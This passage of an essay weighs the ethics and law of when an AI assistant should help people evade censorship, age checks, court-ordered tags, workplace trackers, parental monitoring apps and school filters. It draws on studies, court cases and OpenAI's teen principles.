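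Russia began with an equally narrow rule. Meduza describes a 2018 order that stopped telecoms operators from explaining, on the page announcing a block, how to get around it. The 2024 rule is much wider because it covers the information itself, whoever publishes it. Roskomnadzor can block an assistant, so a developer could lose its Russian users even if it successfully argued that a private answer to one person doesn't popularise anything.

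Chinese rules issued in 2023 hold providers of generative AI services responsible for what those services produce, which would include a domestic assistant's instructions for crossing the national firewall. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom told developers in 2024 that the Online Safety Act applies to some chatbots, including those that search the live web. A developer could therefore face legal trouble if its assistant helped a 14-year-old get past an age check, though the Act's duties concern systems for protecting children rather than individual answers.

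Developers' commitments to follow local law may determine what their assistants do in such places, but they don't show that the law is justified. Explaining something is a form of expression, so a ban on explanations must also meet the requirements of Article 19. Utah's ban has a fair chance of meeting them, because it stops a regulated business from undermining its own age check and leaves everyone else free to discuss VPNs. Russia's ban doesn't meet them, because it exists to protect blocks that mostly don't meet them either.

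### What happens when people get around a block

For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave a randomly chosen group free use of a circumvention tool. Among students who received only the tool, nearly half never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news. Another group received the tool and several months of encouragement, including newsletters and quizzes that rewarded them for finding stories on foreign sites. These students kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped. They learned more about events that the state censored, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about China's economy. Little of this knowledge passed to their roommates.

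An assistant's help can still matter. The students hadn't asked for the tool, and most of them lacked the interest that someone who asks how to reach a particular newspaper already has. But the results do suggest that a few such answers won't bring down a censorship system, which weakens both the highest hopes for such help and a government's claim that it endangers public order.

When China blocked Instagram in September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong, Instagram users in mainland China suddenly had a reason of their own to evade censorship. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) compared millions of social media users' actions before and after the block. Roughly half of the Instagram users it could place in mainland China stopped posting. But millions of people got VPNs, and many went on to join Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked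 years earlier. People who had used Instagram for holiday photographs began to read blocked political pages on Wikipedia and follow Chinese activists. The study has no randomised comparison group, but the changes came so soon after the block that a coincidence is unlikely. Someone who gets a VPN to reach one blocked site can use it to reach others, so an assistant can't assume that the user will visit only the site named in the request.

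Age-verification laws are easier to defend than state censorship, but people seem to look for ways around them too. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) uses Google search data to compare American states that had passed these laws with a weighted mix of states that hadn't. Three months after a law took effect, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest site that ignored the law had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. The data don't measure visits, and they can't distinguish adults who dislike showing a passport from curious 13-year-olds. Still, the laws most likely moved many people to sites with fewer safeguards, which makes them harder to justify as proportionate.

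BMG Research surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026, and 39% said they had got around an age check at least once. Most pretended to be older, typically by giving a false date of birth. Only 7% of all the children said they used a VPN to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games. VPN users' most common reason for having one was privacy. Among those who had bypassed a check, 51% said they had encountered harmful content afterwards. That doesn't show that the bypass led to the exposure, since children who take risks online may do both. Many of the children surveyed answered on a device that a parent had just handed them, which probably made some less candid.

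A general question about VPNs, even from a teenager, is weak evidence of an attempt to reach pornography. A child's request to get past a particular site's age check is much stronger evidence, and an assistant has good reason to decline it. An adult in Utah who would rather not upload an identity card is in a different position, because the statute puts its duties on websites, not visitors. The assistant can tell that person what each kind of check records and that VPNs are legal there.

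### The journalist and the ankle tag

The block that the journalist in Case D wants to get past almost certainly violates Article 19. Reading the newspaper is not wrong and harms nobody, and a ban on telling her how to get past the block would be no better justified than the block. The assistant should help her. Deflecting, for example by advising her to appeal to the ministry that imposed the block, would leave her unable to read the newspaper.

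The strongest reason for caution is her own safety. She needs to know whether the law where she lives punishes the use of a tool or only its sale, and whether police treat possession as suspicious even when it is legal. In Russia, a VPN on her phone could count against her if investigators looked into her for something else. If she has confidential sources, a mistake could expose them too. An assistant that lists kinds of tools but omits these risks gives her a dangerously incomplete answer. If it can search the web, it may be able to summarise the foreign coverage so that she needn't install anything, though the conversation would still be on her account.

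The answer would change if the restriction were narrower. Suppose a court ordered a single page removed because it named a protected witness. The order would block little else, and a user's wish to see the page wouldn't outweigh the danger to the witness.

In the variant, the user wants to escape court-ordered monitoring by an electronic tag. A tag restricts movement and privacy more than expression, so other articles of the covenant apply, but the same questions still help. A court has examined this person's conduct and made an order about him alone, whereas a national firewall has no such individual justification. The order aims to protect someone, and a tag intrudes less than prison. If his former partner relies on the tag, a successful evasion could get her killed. The assistant should refuse to help him defeat it, however unfair he says the order is, because it can't check his account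 and she would be the one harmed if it were wrong.

An AI assistant can still explain to a man under curfew how people ask a court to vary an order, help him record false alerts, and tell him to contact the supervising officer before a hospital visit that would break his curfew.

A government might also use the courts to censor a reporter, putting her under house arrest with the same kind of tag because of what she wrote. The order would violate Article 19, and no former partner would depend on it for protection. Her claim to help is in principle as strong as the journalist's in Case D, but the assistant would have only her word that she was the reporter and not the violent man, and tampering with the tag would probably bring the police to her door within the hour. Referring her to a lawyer or a press-freedom organisation would be safer for her and would do no harm if her story were false.

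## Workplace monitoring and consent

Employers who monitor their staff seldom have to meet a standard as strict as Article 19. They usually argue that the employee consented by taking the job and signing the monitoring policy, and that she can leave if she dislikes it. Most office workers, unlike most citizens, have signed an agreement, so consent might be a stronger justification for employers than for states.

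### What a signature can establish

Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The employee agreed to the monitoring policy.
2. She knew what the policy allowed.
3. She could have refused.
4. An adult who knowingly and freely accepts a term has a duty to keep to it.
5. The employer's actual monitoring stays within the policy.

It follows that the employer may monitor her, and that she breaks her word if she evades the monitoring.

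A new employee agrees to do the work and to follow reasonable instructions during paid hours. She presumably also accepts some checking, since few employers would pay for hours they couldn't verify. But she doesn't agree to everything the company's software can record, just as a householder who lets in a plumber doesn't agree to let him read her letters.

A signed policy goes further, but often not by much. A clause saying that the company "may monitor the use of its systems" could cover a monthly count of log-ins or the reading of every message, and an employee who pictured the first hasn't knowingly accepted the second. A policy that arrives with the first day's paperwork also comes too late to inform the employee's decision to take the job. Cetty, in *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government‘*, cites a survey that found the same problem with non-compete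 agreements, which bar people from working for a rival. More than 30% of the workers who had one learned of it only after accepting the job, and 26% of those said they would have reconsidered the offer had they known.

The duty to keep to accepted terms also has limits. Nobody thinks a signature could authorize a camera in the toilets.

### Whether she could have refused

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that most workers can't meaningfully refuse their employers' terms. Her 2017 book *Private Government* describes employers as governments with "arbitrary, unaccountable power" over the people they govern. She calls a government private when those people have no standing to hold it to account, so even a publicly traded company can be one. She mainly criticizes at-will employment in the United States, which lets employers dismiss workers for almost any reason. The law makes this the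 default, and most workers never get to negotiate.

Anderson's examples reach well beyond working hours. Ford once sent supervisors to workers' homes to check that the homes were clean and that nobody drank. Penn State University threatened to raise employees' health insurance premiums by $100 a month unless they completed a survey that included questions about their sexual and reproductive choices. In her Tanner Lectures, from which the book grew, she contrasts two views of the employment contract. Worker and employer look like equals when the worker is hired or quits, but in between, the worker takes orders and is monitored.

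The economist Tyler Cowen objects that few employers dominate their labour market, and says that even Walmart does so only in a few small parts of the United States. He adds that firms have a reason to offer freedom at work, because it attracts staff without raising everyone's wages. Cetty replies that an employer can have power over workers even where many others exist, since finding an equivalent job takes time and money. He also cites research which often found that jobs with worse conditions don't pay more to compensate, although Cowen's argument implies that they should.

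Cowen concedes that leaving a job is very hard for most workers, though he blames government policies such as the link between health insurance and employment. Who is to blame hardly affects the argument from consent. If an employee would lose her child's medical cover by quitting, staying is weak evidence that she accepts the monitoring. An engineer with three other offers can leave more easily, so her signature is stronger evidence of consent.

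On Anderson's argument, if economic pressure cancels an employee's agreement to accept monitoring, it seems to cancel her agreement to do the work as well. She would still have a duty to work, because that duty doesn't rest on consent alone. She has taken the pay, and fairness requires her to do the work it was for. Fairness also supports some checking of whether she did it, but not access to her conversations with her sister. Anderson accepts that firms need managers with open-ended authority to assign work, and her preferred remedy is to give employees a say in running the firm. A tracker that staff representatives had negotiated would therefore have a much better claim to compliance than the same tracker imposed by email.

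### What the law asks

European law gives an employee's signature on a workplace policy less weight than the argument from consent does. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, a company had told an employee to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. It banned personal use of its equipment, and he signed a copy of the ban. The company recorded his messages for just over a week in July 2007, then confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his fiancée, and dismissed him. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. In 2017, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by eleven votes to six that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life and correspondence.

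He had signed a ban on personal use, but the company had apparently not told him in advance that it might read what he wrote. The Court said that national courts should consider:

- whether the employer gave clear notice, before it began, that it might monitor communications, and of what kind the monitoring would be;
- how far the monitoring went, including whether it covered the content of messages or only their flow, how long it lasted and how many people saw the results;
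- what legitimate reasons the employer had, with weightier ones needed for reading content;
- whether a less intrusive method would have achieved the same aim;
- what the consequences were for the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its declared purpose;
- what safeguards the employee had, especially against the reading of content without advance warning.

Notice is only one of six factors, and it isn't always decisive. The European Court of Human Rights' *Surveillance at workplace* (2022) summarises cases that employers won. In one, a Spanish supermarket secretly filmed staff without the notice Spanish law required, and the Court accepted this because the shop reasonably suspected serious theft. In another, a Portuguese company used a GPS device to check how far a medical representative had driven its car. He knew about the device, and the Portuguese court had relied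 only on the distances it recorded.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives consent even less weight. It requires consent to be freely given, and regulators consider that an employee's rarely is, because she may fear the consequences of refusing. Employers usually have to show instead that the monitoring is necessary for a legitimate interest, and that the employee's interests don't outweigh it. They must also collect only the data they need for that purpose. In December 2024, the French regulator CNIL fined a property company €40,000 over monitoring that included software much like the tracker in Case A. The software logged pauses in keyboard and mouse activity and took regular screenshots.

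American law relies much more on signed consent. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 forbids intercepting communications but makes an exception where one party consents, and a signed policy usually counts as consent. Because the Act concerns communications, it largely doesn't cover software that only counts keystrokes. No general federal statute requires private employers to tell staff about such software. Since May 2022, New York has required employers to give written notice of electronic monitoring and have new employees acknowledge it. Connecticut and Delaware also have notice laws. These laws require employers to disclose monitoring, but don't give employees a right to refuse it and keep their jobs.

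Union activity is the main exception. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who organise, and the federal labour board has long treated spying on them as unlawful interference. An American employer may therefore break the law by monitoring messages to follow a union drive, even if employees have signed a valid consent to general monitoring.

### Whether monitoring achieves its purpose

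An employer that says it needs a tracker to keep people working is making a factual claim, and the evidence for it is poor.

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those who were monitored at work were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. This could be because firms with unruly staff are more likely to monitor them, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees a series of tasks with a chance to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more, and were more likely to hold the person overseeing the surveillance responsible for their own behaviour. Respectful treatment and prompt payment of the promised reward reduced the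 effect. An experiment with brief tasks can't show how monitoring affects people over years in a job, and Thiel and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring does deter some acts, such as theft by restaurant workers.

Studies that pool earlier research find smaller effects in the same direction. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*. They report correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01) and weak correlations with stress (0.11), job satisfaction (−0.10) and counterproductive behaviour such as wasting the firm's resources (0.09). A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress. However, Siegel and colleagues think laboratory studies understate the effects in real workplaces.

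*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that employers who monitor more openly and less invasively can expect better attitudes from their staff. The later journal version, which pooled 94 samples, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but it did find higher stress, whatever form the monitoring took. The two analyses probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

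*The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, a field experiment, suggests one reason for the missing gains. Researchers hired students to sort euro coins and monitored the quality of some students' work. Monitoring improved quality only when it came with harsh penalties, and it made students substantially less punctual with or without them. About 10% of students stole coins, whether or not they were monitored. The monitored students seem to have retaliated for the distrust by being late, which nobody was checking.

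Automated monitoring may provoke more resistance than a human supervisor. In one experiment in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, 117 people came up with ideas while either an algorithm or a person monitored them. Those monitored by an algorithm produced 6.2 ideas on average, compared with 7.7 for those monitored by a person. In the algorithm group, 11.7% criticised the surveillance, while nobody in the other group did.

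Some evidence supports employers' use of monitoring. Zhang, Sun and Jin (2025), in *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance*, followed 223 employees in China and linked better performance both to monitoring meant to develop staff and to monitoring meant to prevent misconduct. They didn't assign the monitoring at random, so the link may exist because well-run firms monitor more. A recent review, *The algorithmic management paradox*, concludes that the effect depends on whether workers experience the system as controlling or as helping them improve.

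A tracker's poor results don't entitle an employee to evade it, since employers are allowed to adopt bad ideas and staff often have to put up with them. But poor results do weaken the claim that the tracker is necessary, and therefore the case for intruding on anyone's privacy.

### Security, productivity and private messages

The evidence about productivity has little bearing on controls that protect other people. A bank that scans outgoing files for account numbers protects its customers from leaks. An employee's duty not to expose those customers doesn't depend on her consent, so it holds even if she signed the staff policy under pressure. An assistant should refuse to help her disable the scan, even if she finds it insulting, but it can help her report a false alarm or ask for an approved way to send a large file. However, employers can call almost any monitoring security, and the need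 to detect stolen data doesn't justify letting a manager read staff gossip.

Productivity tracking mainly serves the employer, so consent matters most for this kind of monitoring. An employer can reasonably expect staff to comply if it gives them clear notice, limits the purpose of the tracking and allows them some say in it. An employer that uses a secret tracker to photograph people in their homes has a much weaker claim to compliance, whatever the contract says.

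Employers need the strongest justification for reading private or union messages. The other people in these conversations have usually not signed any agreement to be monitored. An employer that reads union messages also uses its control of the equipment to weaken the body through which staff could negotiate about monitoring. Such negotiation is the kind of accountability that Anderson says workplaces lack.

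### What evasion can cost

In May 2024, the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen people in its wealth and investment management unit. The bank said in regulatory filings that it had dismissed them for simulated keyboard activity "creating impression of active work", according to Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for ‘Simulation of Keyboard Activity’* (2024). City AM's *Bankers fired for ‘simulating’ being at their keyboards* reports that many had joined within the previous two years, but at least one had been there for more than seven.

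*Wells Fargo has fired a bunch of employees* (Pringle, 2024) describes the employees as having faked keyboard activity instead of working. The bank's disclosures to the financial industry's regulator are narrower. They cite the false impression of working, which an employee could also create after finishing their work, and don't state whether any of the employees had finished theirs or were at home. Devices that simulate activity cost less than $20, but reporters found the reason for the dismissals in the disclosures, and a future employer presumably could too.

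### Case A: the tracker and the union

The assistant should refuse to help the employee in Case A if she is faking activity to bill a client for hours she spends asleep. She would be taking the client's money by deception, and no complaint about her employer's software excuses that.

If she has finished the day's work by two o'clock, she has a much better case for faking activity. She may have signed the policy because she needed the job, the tracker probably does nothing for her output, and an idle afternoon hurts nobody very much. But her employer may be paying for her availability until five, or may want to give her more work, and faking activity hides that she has time. An assistant should decline to help her fake it, and should tell her plainly that people lose their jobs for this. It can instead explain what such software typically records, check whether her contract pays for hours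 or for results, and draft a proposal that her manager judge her by finished work. Her manager may well respond by giving her more to do, which is a real drawback of being honest but doesn't give her a right to deceive him.

The question is hardest when the tracker is wrong. Suppose it marks an employee idle while she reads a printed contract for two hours. Using a device that simulates keystrokes would then make the record more accurate, so the objection to deceiving her employer is much weaker. She could still be fired, because an investigator who finds the device won't know about the contract. The assistant would serve her better by helping her log her offline work and challenge the readings. If the tracker penalises breaks she needs for a medical condition, the assistant can help her ask for an adjustment, which the law may require her employer to make.

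In the variant, the employer uses the software to read staff messages to a union, and the assistant should help the employee. Her signature couldn't waive her colleagues' privacy, the employer has no good reason to read the messages, and in the United States reading them is probably illegal. She also wants only to withhold information, not to plant false information. The most useful advice is to move the conversation to personal phones and private accounts, off the company's network, and to warn her colleagues that the employer may already have the earlier messages. This is safer than tampering with software on a work laptop, which could get her fired and might disable protections that customers rely on. The assistant can also explain how to preserve evidence and complain to the labour board or, in Europe, to a data-protection regulator.

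The assistant can't check the employee's story, but it hardly needs to, because advising her to use her own phone does no harm even if there is no union and she just wants to talk to friends in private. The story would matter more if she asked for help copying company files to that phone, because those files might contain customers' data. If her employer supplies the assistant, the assistant should first warn her that the employer may be able to read the conversation.

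## Parental controls and a child's growing independence

A parent who installs a monitoring app can't rely on consent the way an employer does. A nine-year-old doesn't understand what she would be agreeing to, and a 15-year-old who objects can't leave, as an employee could. Parents usually justify the app as being for the child's own good. Philosophers use the term "paternalism" for limiting a person's choices for that person's benefit.

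Paternalism towards adults is hard to defend because adults have autonomy, the right to make decisions about their own lives, including bad ones such as spending their savings on a boat they can't sail. Children gain this right gradually, because the abilities it depends on develop gradually and at different speeds. A 13-year-old may judge her classmates well but see nothing odd in a 30-year-old man asking when her parents go out.

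### Feinberg's open future

In a 1980 essay, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg asked what parents owe to the adult their child will become. Adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted, but only adults can exercise others, such as the right to choose a religion. Feinberg argued that someone can violate these adult rights before the child is old enough to exercise them. A two-month-old can't walk down the pavement, but anyone who cut off her legs would violate her future right to do so. He called such rights "rights-in-trust", and together they make up what he called the child's right to an open future. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that, in Feinberg's view, a trustee protects these rights partly against the child and partly against the parents.

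A child's future independence is a reason for some monitoring and against other monitoring. Stopping a 12-year-old from sending nude photographs to a stranger protects options the child might otherwise lose for good. But if a parent reads every message until the child turns 18, the child reaches adulthood without ever having judged people unsupervised.

Joseph Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), argues that Feinberg's derivation fails. Respecting autonomy means respecting the decisions autonomous people make now. A small child isn't yet autonomous, so her future right to choose as an adult doesn't by itself forbid others to choose for her today. The example of the legs is misleading because amputation would violate the infant's present right to bodily integrity even if she were never going to walk. The right's content is also unclear. A strict reading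 would require parents to keep open every option the future adult might permissibly want, which no parent could do. A milder reading requires only a reasonable range of options, but then another moral argument is needed to determine which options matter.

Millum's objection leaves only the modest claim that children are entitled to develop the capacity to run their own lives, which hardly anyone disputes. A teenager presumably needs some practice at making unsupervised decisions for that, but this doesn't settle whether a parent should read a particular 15-year-old's messages.

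### Evolving capacities

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) takes a similar approach without Feinberg's theory. It says that parents should guide children in a way that fits their "evolving capacities". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes that most countries have ratified it, though the United States has not.

The Committee on the Rights of the Child, which oversees the convention, applied this idea to digital life in its *General comment No. 25* (2021). It says parents' monitoring should be proportionate and change as the child's abilities grow. Digital surveillance of children should not be routine, indiscriminate or hidden from the child, and whoever carries it out should consider the least intrusive means that would work. The Committee also warns that tracking technology can stop a child from reaching a helpline, and that privacy may be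 vital where parents "themselves pose a threat to the child's safety". It wants online counselling services to be exempt from any requirement for parental consent.

These recommendations are addressed to governments, which are supposed to advise parents. They give a 15-year-old no practical way to have an app removed.

### Why parents have authority, and where it stops

Raz's test gives parents of young children a strong claim to authority. A nine-year-old who follows her parents' rules about strangers will protect herself better than if she relied on her own judgment. Parents also know their child better than any official does, and they have to deal with the consequences if something goes wrong. They needn't wait for proof of a threat before checking, because a child may not recognise the threat or may be too ashamed to mention it.

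But this authority exists for the child's benefit. In *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003), Peter Vallentyne argues that parents hold the right to raise a child only if this serves the child's best interests, and concludes that parents have significantly fewer rights than people generally think. On that view, a parent may check for signs of grooming, when an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, but has no similar right to read about a daughter's crush out of curiosity. The right to monitor also weakens as the child gets older, because during adolescence friendship becomes one of the matters that Raz exempted from authority.

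The National Youth Rights Association argues that parents who block social media violate young people's right to free speech. This is more plausible for a 17-year-old organising a protest than for a nine-year-old. The Nuffield Foundation's *The monitored generation* (2025) is more moderate, and distinguishes collaborative oversight from invasive surveillance by whether the young person consents. A parent's authority can't rest entirely on the child's agreement, but a teenager who helped set the rules has much less reason to evade them.

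### Do parents learn more by watching or by listening?

Researchers long believed that close monitoring kept teenagers out of trouble, but most of their studies measured "monitoring" by asking how much parents knew, not what they did to find out. Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, surveyed 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents, and found that the parents' knowledge came mainly from what their children told them. This disclosure was also more closely linked to low delinquency than the parents' own efforts to find out were, for both boys and girls.

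The survey can't show that disclosure prevents delinquency, since teenagers with nothing to hide may talk more. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, add that only one item in the disclosure measure asked about teenagers' willingness to tell, so some of the disclosure may not have been voluntary. The study also predates monitoring apps, so the parents' "surveillance" consisted of asking questions and setting rules about whereabouts.

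Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, accept that parents learn most from what their children tell them, but argue that monitoring can do more than inform parents. A teenager who knows that her parents could check her location may stay away from certain places, even if they never open the app. The paper found three studies that estimated how much of monitoring's effect on outcomes such as delinquency and drug use came through parents' knowledge, and the estimates ranged from only 6% to 34%. Only one of the three measured monitoring first, then knowledge, then behaviour. If deterrence explains the rest of the effect, that supports open monitoring, since an app can't deter a child who doesn't know about it.

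Heavy-handed parents may also lose their best source of information, which is what their children choose to tell them. *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control* (Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) questioned 1,215 adolescents in eight countries at ages 13, 15 and 16. Those who felt overcontrolled later told their parents less. Rules about reporting where they were going made no difference over time, and parents' questions seemed to encourage voluntary disclosure. Manipulation, such as inducing guilt or withdrawing affection, was the parental behaviour that predicted feeling overcontrolled. An app that reads private messages might feel much the same to a teenager, but the study didn't test that.

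### The apps themselves

Most monitoring apps do little to help families talk. In 2017, *Parental Control vs. Teen Self-Regulation*, by Wisniewski, Ghosh and colleagues, examined 75 Android apps for teenagers' online safety. Of the 382 instances of safety features in these apps, 89% supported parental control and 11% helped teenagers manage their own behaviour. Fewer than 1% encouraged parents and teenagers to discuss what happened online. The paper cites mixed evidence on whether filters work. One study of home computers found that parental-control software cut the odds of unwanted exposure to sexual material by 65%, while another found no significant effect on exposure to explicit content.

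A year later, Ghosh, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, in *Safety vs. Surveillance*, analysed 736 reviews that children aged 8 to 19 had posted about such apps. Of these, 76% gave one star, the lowest rating. The most common complaints were that the apps were too restrictive and invaded privacy. About a fifth were favourable, and some of those reviewers said an app had helped them control their phone use or kept them safe. Angry children are probably more likely to post reviews than contented ones, so the percentages don't show what most children think.

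*A Matter of Control or Safety?*, from the same group, surveyed 215 American parents and their teenagers. Parents who granted little autonomy were the most likely to use monitoring apps, and more parental control was associated with more online risk. The apps may have increased the risk, but parents may also have installed them after something bad had happened.

Newer surveys are less alarming. Boele, Bülow and Keijsers (2026), in *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances*, surveyed 525 Dutch pairs of parents and adolescents. Nearly all the parents tracked something, and 65.7% tracked location. Most adolescents accepted being tracked, though they were less happy about parents tracking their location than their school marks. Tracking was not associated with adolescents' anxiety or other measures of well-being, but it was associated with overprotective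 parenting. In the United States, *Prevalence and Correlates of Digital Location Tracking Among Parents of Teenagers* found that, in 2,736 families with teenagers aged 14 to 17, 76% of parents had location tracking switched on and 34% checked it daily. Families in which parents checked about once a week were doing best, and open tracking was associated with better family functioning than covert tracking.

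Both surveys collected data at a single point in time, so they can't separate causes from effects. They also don't cover parents reading private messages, which is what the 15-year-old in Case C objects to. The evidence doesn't show whether message monitoring protects or harms teenagers, but it does give parents good reason to be open about monitoring and to keep talking with their teenagers.

### OpenAI's principles for under-18s

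Unlike a parent deciding whether to monitor a child, an assistant usually doesn't know the child's age. A message like "my dad reads all my texts, how do I hide them?" could come from a bored 12-year-old, a girl whose father hits her, or a boy whose new online friend has told him to keep their chats secret. It could also come from the online friend, looking for instructions to pass on.

In December 2025, OpenAI added Under-18 Principles to its Model Spec to cover ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) lists four commitments for the model: to put teenagers' safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships and trusted resources, to treat teenagers neither as children nor as adults, and to be open about what they can expect. It also calls for extra care with certain subjects, including self-harm,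 dangerous activities and "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior".

The company was also beginning to use age prediction software, which estimates whether an account belongs to a minor. When the software can't estimate this with confidence, ChatGPT gives the user the teenage version, which adults can leave by verifying their age. Parents can adjust their teenagers' use of ChatGPT through parental controls. Other companies that build products on OpenAI's open-weight models get less guidance on secrecy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies in six areas, including violent content and dangerous challenges, but none on secrecy or evading parental controls.

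AI assistants have good reasons to be wary of secrets, since people who groom children ask for secrecy and a teenager hiding an overdose needs an adult quickly. But a child hiding from abuse also asks for help with a secret that involves danger. A model trained to treat secrecy as a warning sign might tell her to talk to her parents, or refuse and leave her with no one to ask for help. If a violent father manages her account through the parental controls, any alert about her distress could go to him.

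The principles don't require any of this. The unsafe behaviour is the father's, a trusted adult can be a teacher or an aunt, and the commitment to put safety first favours protecting her. But reading them this way requires the model to infer that abuse is possible when the child hasn't mentioned it. A safer rule would be never to assume the trusted adult is a parent when the child wants to hide something from a parent.

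Defaulting to the teenage version is sensible when the risk is explicit content, since an adult loses little. But a woman hiding messages from a violent partner could lose more, because she might get advice meant for a 15-year-old until she proves her age. The principles also apply the same four commitments to a 13-year-old and someone a month short of 18, although the American Psychological Association, which OpenAI consulted, recommends more protection for younger users.

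### Case C at nine, 15 and 17

Whatever the user's age, the assistant should first say that a monitoring app may be recording the conversation, and only then ask why the user wants to hide the messages. If it asks first, a child might describe a beating on a phone her father monitors, and she could be beaten again.

If the user is nine, the assistant should refuse to help hide messages from their parents. Parents have the most authority over young children, and a nine-year-old who wants secret messages may be acting on someone else's instructions. The assistant can ask whether anyone has told the child to keep a secret, and suggest other adults to talk to in case a parent is the problem. ChatGPT isn't open to children under 13, as eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* notes, but a nine-year-old can borrow a parent's account.

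A 15-year-old who asks for help getting around a parent's monitoring app has a claim to privacy, and the assistant shouldn't assume the request is a sign of wrongdoing. It should still decline to help disable the app or falsify its data, because the parent may have installed it after finding messages from an adult stranger. The assistant can explain what such apps generally record and help the teenager propose something less intrusive, such as letting the parent keep tracking location but not read chats with school friends. If the parent refuses, a teenager who has done nothing wrong remains under an intrusive control. That is a serious harm, but the assistant can't tell this teenager from one who is about to meet the stranger.

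Some 15-year-olds are in danger even though they aren't currently being abused. For example, a gay teenager may have good reason to think that his parents would throw him out if they knew he was gay. For that reason, the assistant should help him keep any mention of his sexuality off his monitored phone and find a school counsellor or a support line.

Parents have little claim left to supervise a 17-year-old's friendships. If nothing suggests danger, the assistant can help the user keep ordinary conversations private by using their own device and accounts. It should add that parents may take back a phone they pay for if the user removes a monitoring app from it. A 15-year-old can claim to be 17, so the assistant should watch for signs of trouble, such as a much older boyfriend who insists on secrecy. Parents' authority ends when their child turns 18, so an adult child needs nobody's permission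 to turn off location tracking. Tracking often continues past that age. In Mott Poll's *Safety or Surveillance* (2026), 52% of American parents said they tracked the location of a child aged 18 to 25.

When the parent is abusive, the child's age matters much less. Parental authority exists for the child's benefit, so it can't include a right to cut the child off from help. The assistant should help keep the child's requests for help private, whether the child is nine or 17. Using a phone at school or at a friend's house is usually safer than tampering with the monitoring app, because a sudden gap in the records may alert the parent. The assistant should give the number of a child helpline and, if the danger is immediate, tell the child to call the emergency services from the nearest phone.

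A child who invents the abuse to get this advice gains little beyond a helpline number. The harder possibility is that the "aunt" she wants to text in secret is a man who has coached her to say that her father hits her. The assistant can't rule this out, so it should always try to involve a second adult, such as a teacher or helpline counsellor, who can talk to the child and find out who the aunt is.

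## School filters and exam proctoring

A school acts partly in the parents' place, so its authority to filter the web has much the same basis as theirs and, like theirs, weakens as pupils grow up. An examiner's authority rests instead on a duty to treat every candidate the same and to give employers, patients and other universities a truthful account of who passed. A pupil who gets past the filter to read football news mostly affects herself, although she may distract a classmate or let malicious software onto the network. Defeating proctoring software affects others more, because they will compete against the resulting mark or rely on it.

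### What American schools have to block

Many schools block more than the Children's Internet Protection Act, a federal law from 2000, requires. According to a guide from the FCC, the American communications regulator, the Act applies to schools and libraries that take federal discounts on internet access. They must block pictures that are obscene, that are child pornography or, on computers that minors use, that are "harmful to minors". Schools must also monitor what minors do online and hold at least one public hearing or meeting before they adopt their internet safety policy.

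The statute defines "harmful to minors" as sexual images without serious value for minors. Written pages about contraception or suicide fall outside that definition, as do games and news. A school that blocks this material has either chosen to or bought a product with broad categories and left them on.

Restrictive filter settings block a lot of useful material. In 2002, Caroline Richardson and colleagues tested seven filtering products for the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, using about 3,000 health sites and 500 pornographic ones. At the least restrictive settings, the filters blocked 87% of the pornographic sites and 1.4% of the health sites. At the most restrictive, they blocked 91% of the pornographic sites and 24% of the health sites. Filters have changed since then, but in 2024 the news site The Markup obtained records from American school districts and found that schools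 were still blocking sites about sex education and suicide prevention, including the Trevor Project, which runs a crisis line for young LGBTQ people.

A pupil who asks about a blocked page usually wants what is on it, and an assistant can often supply that without bypassing the filter. It can explain contraception as a health teacher would, give her the number of a crisis line, and draft a request to unblock the site. A school might object to that too, but few school rules are as clearly outweighed as one that keeps a pupil from a suicide helpline. The assistant should still decline to help her disable the filter on a school laptop, because that would also give her access to everything the filter rightly blocks. If she only wants to play games during lessons, the school is entitled to say no, and she loses very little.

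### Why helping someone cheat is unfair

The case against helping a candidate cheat has five premises:

1. A qualification tells other people what its holder can do.
2. It can do this only if candidates sit the exam under the same rules and mostly keep them.
3. Honest candidates give up advantages, such as notes or a friend's help, on the understanding that the others will too.
4. A candidate who cheats in secret exploits their restraint, may take a place that one of them earned, and misleads anyone who relies on the result.
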